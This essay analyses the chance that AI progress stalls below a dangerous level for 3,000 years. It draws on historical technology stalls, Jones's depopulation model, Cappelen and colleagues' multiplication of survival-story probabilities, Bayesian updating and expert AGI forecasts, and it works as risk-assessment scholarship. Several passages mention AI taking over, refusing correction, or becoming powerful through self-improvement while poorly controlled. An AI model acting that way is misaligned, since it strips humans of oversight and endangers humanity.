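Other technologies have stood still for much longer than AI did. Airlines have flown passengers at roughly 900 km/h since the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, partly because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. But Concorde carried passengers at more than twice that speed from 1976 to 2003. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and few travellers would pay the fare. The United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and most routes were closed to Concorde. In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a test aircraft faster than sound, and that June President Trump ordered the regulator to lift the ban.

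Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has since. NASA's share of American federal spending fell from over 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975. The United States had won its race with the Soviet Union, and no other reason for going seemed worth the price.

In both cases engineers had already shown that more was possible, but physics made it expensive and too few people wanted to pay. AI could stall in the same way if each further gain needed vastly more computing power, as Ord's reading of the scaling laws suggests. Companies might settle for systems that do office work cheaply and see no profit in spending trillions on the next step.

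There are two reasons to doubt that a stall caused by high costs would last. Armies pay for research that makes no profit, and a more capable AI offers a military advantage that a faster airliner does not. The price of developing AI is also likely to fall, because the cost of a given amount of computation has dropped for decades, whereas a flight to the Moon has to lift the same weight out of the same gravity every time.

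Nuclear fusion is a closer match for a stall caused purely by difficulty. Physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, and no fusion plant sells electricity. The underlying science has still improved, and in December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel capsule after putting 2.05 megajoules of laser light into it. Fusion is evidence that a problem can go unsolved for most of a century despite good funding, but not that it can go unsolved for 3,000 years.

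A permanent ceiling is easier to recognise. Radio messages have travelled at the speed of light since the 1890s, and engineers don't try to send faster ones because a known physical law forbids it. Nobody has found a comparable law that would keep machine intelligence below the dangerous level.

### Fewer people to look

The calculation with a fixed yearly chance assumes that the search continues at the same strength. Bostrom points out that a pattern that might break in any period will almost certainly break eventually, unless the chance of a break shrinks towards zero fast enough. A falling population could shrink that chance, and this is the best argument for a lasting stall.

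Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, works out the consequences. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, is one of the four who measured how research productivity falls. He starts from birth rates. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. In the 2019 figures he uses, women had 1.8 on average in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain, and China's figure has since fallen to about one. Most economic models assume a constant or growing population, but Jones lets it shrink:

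growth rate of A = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

N = N₀ × e^(−ηt)

A is the stock of ideas, N is the number of people, and η is the rate at which their number falls. The exponent λ measures how much extra people help, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and α is a constant. With a constant population, ideas keep accumulating without limit, though more and more slowly. With a shrinking one they approach a ceiling:

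A* = A₀ × (1 + βg ÷ λη)^(1/β)

Here g is the initial growth rate of ideas. If productivity grows at 1 per cent a year and the population falls by 1 per cent a year, income per person ends up only 60 to 90 per cent higher than now, for values of β that fit the evidence. The stock of ideas gets halfway to its ceiling in 85 to 133 years. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stop rising while the population gradually disappears.

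In the earlier example, where β was 1 and compute stayed constant, AI algorithms became about 1,250 times better over a thousand years. If research effort instead fell by 1 per cent a year, they would never become more than about 126 times better, a gain that takes under four years at the recent pace. Falling research effort would therefore put a ceiling on progress even if no law of nature did.

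A shrinking population has the same effect on breakthroughs. Suppose the yearly chance of ending the stall starts at 0.1 per cent and falls in step with a population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year. The chances for all future years add up to 0.1, and the probability that nobody ever ends the stall is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. If the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent, the probability is 37 per cent. If it starts at the 6 per cent suggested by the AI winters, the probability is well under 1 per cent.

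But at that rate of decline, the population would fall from eight billion today to fewer than 400,000 in a thousand years, and the last people would die within 2,500 years. Cappelen and colleagues count a drastic fall in numbers that lasts for thousands of years as a failure to survive, whatever the cause. It would be better if the population fell to about 100 million and stayed there. If the yearly chance of the stall ending started at 0.1 per cent, the stall would then have about an 88 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years.

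Several things could change this outcome, and Jones says his results are not a forecast. Groups with many children could eventually make up most of the population. He mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women had more than seven children on average in recent decades. A group of a million people that grew by 2 per cent a year would number eight billion in about 450 years, if its customs lasted that long. New discoveries could also greatly reduce deaths.

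His other caveat is that AI could produce ideas in place of the missing people. This caveat matters most here, because an AI stalled below the dangerous level would still be useful to researchers. By 2026 AI agents were already doing much of the engineering in AI research, and the number of agents depends on chips and electricity rather than births. So the stall would last only if research still needed something that only people could supply.

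Scientific knowledge can also disappear. Jones cites evidence that technology declined over thousands of years among Tasmania's small population. His model leaves out such losses, and he notes that living standards would fall instead of levelling off if people forgot ideas at a steady rate. Bostrom says that for most of human history technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice. A stall of thousands of years in a world of few people would therefore not be new.

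Whether this kind of stall would count as technical is debatable, because the difficulty of the science only partly explains it. A larger population could have solved the same problem. Cappelen and colleagues leave readers to decide how to classify such mixed cases.

### Collapse and loss of interest

A nuclear war or a pandemic could end AI research by ending the civilisation that pays for it. Bostrom observes that all recorded collapses were local, and that other advanced societies carried on. He finds it hard to think of a worldwide collapse that people would survive but never recover from. Recovery might take a long time, though. Lewis Dartnell, a British scientist who has written about rebuilding civilisation, points out that most of the easily reached coal and oil is gone.

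Civilisation might also collapse repeatedly, each time before anyone built dangerous AI. Bostrom thinks this would need a carefully balanced mechanism, strong enough to bring down every advanced society but too weak to kill everyone. If each cycle lasted 500 years and had a 20 per cent chance of producing dangerous AI before the collapse, the chance of going six cycles, or 3,000 years, without it would be 0.8⁶, about 26 per cent. Few people would call this a technical plateau, since the science would have been within reach each time. If the collapses kept the population very low, it would not count as a survival story either.

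People might also stop wanting better AI. Bostrom asks how enough unwillingness could arise, how it could reach every country and underground group, and what would stop later generations from changing their minds. He thinks it would last longest under a very stable political system that used surveillance and control of the population to keep things as they were. A ban enforced in this way is a cultural plateau. A loss of interest without a ban is not clearly a technical or a cultural plateau, because the science wouldn't be too hard and nobody would have forbidden it.

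The record of resistance to automation gives little support to either possibility. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say that labour unrest has mostly delayed automation, and that they know of no good example of it leading to a permanent ban in any field. They mention that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. That rule has lasted for decades, but drivers in nearly all other states fill their own tanks. AI developers in a country with a ban would likewise have rivals abroad.

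The causes that could most plausibly hold AI back for thousands of years are mostly not technical, though depopulation is a partial exception. Otherwise, a technical plateau would last that long only if AI reached a true ceiling or a problem so hard that people would expect to take many thousands of years to solve it.

### Whether the horizon is too long

Hardly anything people have set up has lasted 3,000 years, so a critic could object that choosing this horizon decides the question in advance. The horizon also weakens the other survival stories. Svarc notes that both premises of the argument for catastrophe include a time limit of a few thousand years, so a ban, harmless goals or oversight would also have to hold for that long. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing every year, each would have the same 5 per cent chance as a stall of lasting 3,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues say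 that over thousands of years even nation-states carry serious risks of extinction-level catastrophe. Showing that the plateau would probably end within 3,000 years therefore doesn't show that it is less reliable than the alternatives.

They chose the long period partly to include harm that builds up slowly. The long period also suits the claim they are testing, because a stall that ends only passes the danger on to later generations. There is also reason to hold the plateau to a stricter test than a ban, since a government can restore a ban after someone breaks it, but nobody can undo the discovery of how to build extremely powerful AI.

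For most decisions it is more useful to consider a shorter period. A stall of fifty years is far more likely than one of 3,000, and it would still cover most of the remaining life of a person who is 40 now. It would also give governments time to make agreements, which tend to take decades. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force 25 years after the first bomb. An international ban on using chemical weapons dates from 1925, but a ban on possessing them came into force only in 1997. Safety research and treaties over those fifty years could cut the chance of catastrophe, for example from 20 per cent to 10, though these figures are invented.

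Hardware might keep improving while the methods stood still, which could reduce the value of a stall. If the price of computation halved every two and a half years, it would fall a millionfold in fifty years. The sudden breakthrough that Byrnes fears would then be more dangerous.

The delay would also leave people exposed to other dangers that Bostrom thinks advanced AI could help prevent. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, including one in ten from AI. That leaves about 7 per cent from other causes, or a little over 3 per cent for fifty years. Even if AI would have removed all the other dangers immediately, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than about three percentage points.

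Fifty years without progress would also be evidence for a ceiling, but its strength would depend on how soon a breakthrough had been expected. Someone who began with 10 per cent credence in a ceiling, and otherwise expected stalls to end as fast as the AI winters did, should have raised that credence to about 76 per cent by then. Someone who began with the same credence, but otherwise put the yearly chance of a breakthrough at 0.1 per cent, should still be at about 10 per cent, because they would have expected fifty years without progress anyway.

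## Putting a probability on the plateau

Cappelen and colleagues turn their four survival stories into a single figure by multiplying the chances that they fail:

P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

The probability of each survival story after the first assumes that the earlier ones have failed. "AI Survival Stories" compares this to tossing four weighted coins in turn, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails. The technical plateau is the first coin, so its probability doesn't depend on the other three, and people who disagree about bans or alignment can still discuss it.

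### One factor among four

To illustrate the method, Cappelen and colleagues invent five characters and give each a set of probabilities:

| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
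| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |

These are examples, and none of them is the philosophers' own estimate.

For the cultural plateau fan, the chance of destruction is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 47.9 per cent. Raising only the probability of a technical plateau, from 0.05 to 0.5, would lower this to 25.2 per cent. Halving the chance that the plateau fails halves the chance of destruction, whatever the other figures are. To get below 5 per cent by changing only the probability of a technical plateau, the cultural plateau fan would have to raise it to slightly above 0.9, while the moderate optimist would need only 0.6.

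Someone who became more confident in the plateau would often have reason to change the other figures too. If the science is harder than it looked, dangerous AI will probably arrive later even without a plateau, which would give people more time to agree on a ban or work on alignment.

Cappelen and colleagues point out that if the two plateaus together have an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity, there is still a 20 per cent chance of extremely powerful AI. Alignment or oversight must then succeed at least 75 per cent of the time to keep the risk of destruction under 5 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent is already a lot to ask, because if a ban has a 30 per cent chance, as the cultural plateau fan estimates, the technical plateau would need a probability of about 71 per cent.

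The results in the table are correct, but the preprint and the journal version share three slips:

- They say the strong optimist thinks survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does. In fact the optimist thinks destruction 6,561 times less likely. The two chances of survival are 99.99 and 34.4 per cent, so survival is only about 2.9 times more likely.
- A further character, who gives each story between 0.05 and 0.25, is supposed to end up with a risk between 24 and 81 per cent. The lower figure should be 32 per cent, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316. Multiplying 0.75 by itself five times gives 24.
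- The table's caption multiplies the chances that the stories succeed, though the figures come from multiplying the chances that they fail.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) starts from a similar point, with the formula p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]. Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives and p₂ the chance that it takes over, while p₃ and p₄ cover the ways the AI in charge could be badly aligned or refuse correction. Here too, a higher chance that powerful AI never arrives lowers the final result. But 1 − p₁ includes bans and lack of money as well as scientific barriers, so it should be larger than the probability of a technical plateau. The paper also requires a time horizon, without which the figure means little.

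### An estimate in three steps

A technical plateau requires that AI hit a scientific barrier, that the barrier lie below the dangerous level, and that it last. Each condition has its own probability, which assumes the earlier conditions hold. The inputs below are illustrative judgements made as if in August 2025, just after GPT-5 had disappointed many people, so that later progress can serve as new evidence.

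The chance that AI stops improving because nobody knows how to take it further is 0.5. Growth in computing power has to slow, and many tasks have no reliable check that AI can be trained against, but better algorithms could make up for both.

The chance that AI stalled in this way would be harmless is 0.6. The best models of that summer could complete software tasks of about two hours half the time, which was still below the dangerous level. The chance is no higher because AI used in large numbers and over long periods brings dangers of its own.

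With 10 per cent credence in a ceiling and, if there is none, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of finding a way past the barrier, the chance that the stall lasts 3,000 years is 0.14, as calculated earlier.

| Input | Sceptical | Central | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stalls for scientific reasons | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The stalled AI is harmless | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The stall lasts 3,000 years | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
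| **Technical plateau** | **0.9%** | **4.2%** | **43%** |

The central estimate depends most on the duration. Changing that input alone from 0.14 to 0.77 raises the estimate from 4.2 to 23 per cent, while using the generous value for either of the other inputs raises it only to about 6 per cent. The 0.77 assumes that people would need ten thousand years, on average, to find a way past the barrier.

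The central result is close to the cultural plateau fan's 0.05. The result could reach the strong optimist's 0.9 only if all three inputs were at least 0.9, because a product of probabilities is never larger than the smallest one.

Two features of this method lower the estimate. It assumes that safety ends when the stall ends, although the next AI technique could also stall below the dangerous level. Splitting any claim into enough steps also makes it look unlikely, because few people assign probabilities very close to 1. There are only three steps here, but the central figure is better read as "a few per cent, perhaps ten" than as 4.2 per cent.

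### Updating on progress since August 2025

Bayes' rule shows how much a belief should change when new evidence arrives. If T is the technical plateau and E is the evidence, then:

P(T given E) = P(E given T) × P(T) ÷ [P(E given T) × P(T) + P(E given not T) × P(not T)]

The evidence here is that the Epoch index kept rising from August 2025 to September 2026, with no sign of flattening. If there is going to be a technical plateau, the barrier lies somewhere between the level of August 2025 and the dangerous level. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere in that range and that AI has since covered half the distance. The chance of not having met it yet is then 0.5. Without a plateau, continued progress was likely but not certain, because there could have been a temporary setback, so the chance is perhaps 0.9. The central estimate becomes:

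0.5 × 0.042 ÷ (0.5 × 0.042 + 0.9 × 0.958) = 0.024

The same evidence lowers the alignment fan's probability of a plateau from 0.1 to about 0.06, the moderate optimist's from 0.5 to 0.36, and the strong optimist's from 0.9 to 0.83. A year of fast progress should therefore make a confident believer in the plateau slightly less confident, but it shouldn't change their mind.

How much to revise the estimate depends on how much of the distance to the dangerous level AI is assumed to have covered. If AI had covered only a tenth of it, the evidence would be equally likely either way and the estimate would stay at 4.2 per cent. If AI had covered nine-tenths, the estimate would drop to 0.5 per cent. The thresholds that developers reported reaching in 2026 suggest that AI has covered much of the distance for hacking and less of it for biological weapons.

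Evidence also counts only where the two sides expected different things. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on tests such as FrontierMath than people who expected it later. Scores on such tests can therefore help to tell the two views apart. But someone who expects a plateau because so much work lacks reliable checks would also have predicted high scores in mathematics. That person has had little reason to change their estimate, because METR's staff found none of the models' test designs useful in November 2026.

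### What the experts forecast

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides an outside check on these figures. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80 per cent. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, also said 80 per cent and gave 2047 as the median year.

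It is tempting to read the other 20 per cent as the experts' probability of a plateau. There are several reasons not to:

- The question stops at 2100. AGI that arrived in 2150 would count among the 20 per cent, though it would end a plateau that has to last thousands of years.
- The definition is demanding. A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. AI could miss that standard in a few occupations, or on price, and still be dangerous.
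- A ban, a war or a collapse of investment could also prevent AGI, and none of these is a scientific barrier.
- The panelists might disagree about whether a system qualified.

The 20 per cent is more useful as an upper limit. AI that met the definition would almost certainly be above the safe level, because its owners could run it in large numbers. So if the panel is right, the chance of a technical plateau should be below 20 per cent, perhaps well below. Taken together, the panel's answers imply roughly a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2065 and 80 per cent by 2100, so the chance that it has not arrived falls by half over those 35 years, from 40 to 20 per cent. If it kept halving at that pace, only 2.5 per cent would remain by 2205. But the panel's answers do not cover the 22nd century, and people who expect a real ceiling would object that the chance stops falling at some point.

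The panel's record on nearer questions suggests caution about its longer-range forecasts. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80 per cent reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert forecast, notes that every group has brought its estimates forward in recent years and none seems especially reliable.

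### Whether the figure means anything

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects to this way of calculating. He uses an old distinction in economics between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where nobody can know them or no odds exist. He argues that much of what matters about AI falls under uncertainty, and that the multiplication leaves it out.

Grossi's main example is the possibility of survival stories that nobody has thought of. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a factor for these. If every story has an even chance of coming true, a fifth one lowers the chance of destruction from 6.25 to about 3.1 per cent. But if the extra factor contained four separate stories at the same odds, the result would be 0.4 per cent. Nobody knows how many it contains, so Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving it a number or a range. The chance of destruction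 would then make sense only for an assumed value of that factor.

Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, raises a milder version of the same problem, which is that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For instance, several superhuman AI systems might hold one another in check without any human overseeing them. He therefore treats the product as an upper bound on the risk. He would pair it with the usual arguments for catastrophe, which give a lower bound because they miss some of the ways things could go wrong. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare the task to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered most of the likely reasons for staying away.

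An overlooked survival story would not change the probability of the technical plateau, because the plateau is the first coin. But Grossi's objection does apply to the estimate of how long a stall would last. Nobody can list the methods that people have yet to invent, and the one-in-a-thousand yearly chance is not based on any measurement. He is right that the central estimate deserves little trust, but some estimates are still harder to defend than others. A probability of 0.9, for example, depends on three separate claims that are each hard to defend. It is therefore sensible to look for conclusions that hold for any probability between 1 and 43 per cent.

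Grossi also argues that the later stories depend on one another. If people would need aligned AI to oversee other AI, some methods of oversight fail when alignment fails. On his figures, this raises the chance of destruction from 6.25 to 9.375 per cent. He calls that an increase of roughly 33 per cent, but it is 50 per cent. Treating bans as a further method of oversight raises the chance to 10.4 per cent.

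One of his scenarios also applies to stalls. A frightening accident leads to a ban, funding dries up, and AI later becomes powerful anyway, mostly by improving itself. Because research had lapsed, people understand that AI less well and are worse at controlling it. The same could happen after a long stall that drove researchers out of the field. The multiplication leaves this out. Once the plateau fails, it uses the same chances for alignment and oversight whether AI became dangerous after steady progress or after a forty-year stall.

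### What a believer in the plateau should do

Cappelen and colleagues say that if the technical plateau is real, avoiding destruction requires "very little of us", and safety research can turn to lesser harms. The other stories require more of us, and one of them conflicts with this advice. If humanity's best hope is a ban, Cappelen and colleagues think safety advocates should use accidents to win support for one. They warn that a safety technology that prevents a moderate disaster may also prevent the ban that would have followed. Someone who believes in the plateau need not worry about this and should prevent as many accidents as possible. They could also rely on courts to award damages afterwards, since humanity would survive any accident.

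Cappelen and colleagues point out in a note that when we choose a strategy, the chance of destruction under that strategy may matter more than the overall chance. Suppose a research programme would raise the cultural plateau fan's probability of alignment from 0.2 to 0.3. If the probability of a technical plateau is 0.05, the programme lowers the chance of destruction by 6 percentage points. If it is 0.5, the reduction is about 3 points, and if it is 0.9, about 0.6. So even someone 90 per cent sure of the plateau should think the programme has roughly one chance in 160 of preventing humanity's destruction. If the probability of a plateau is only a few per cent, as on the central estimate, it hardly reduces the programme's value.

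If the plateau is real, money spent on precautions against superintelligence is wasted, and strict rules may have delayed useful products. These losses matter, but they are limited and reversible. Some precautions are useful either way. For example, testing whether models can help with hacking and weapons protects people from AI well below the level that threatens humanity. A developer or government that is unsure about the plateau should start with those precautions and be slower to adopt measures that make sense only against superintelligence.

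A temporary stall is more likely than a lasting plateau. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, expects stalls to end and thinks they are a bad time for safety policy. Politicians relax, and companies press them to remove rules to get progress moving again. People who warned of fast progress lose credibility. Meanwhile, more businesses build AI into their work. When a new method arrives, customers adopt it as fast as developers can scale it up on cheaper chips, which leaves little time to find its faults. The new method may also be dangerous in ways that the old precautions don't address.

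Leicht advises against policies that depend on a particular forecast. Governments should give regulators the staff, access and tools to follow the field, so they can notice when a stall is ending. Advocates should say openly that progress might pause, so that a pause would not discredit them.

The likely length of a stall affects which work should come first. On the central inputs, the chance of a harmless stall lasting at least fifty years is about 29 per cent. If stalls end as fast as the AI winters did, that chance falls to about 4 per cent, but the chance of one lasting at least ten years is still about 18 per cent. Governments should therefore begin with what they can finish in a few years, such as training inspectors, agreeing on how companies report incidents and tracking where the large stocks of chips are. Treaties and the harder parts of alignment research take longer, so work on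 them should also start early in the stall, while the field still has people who know how the last generation of systems worked.
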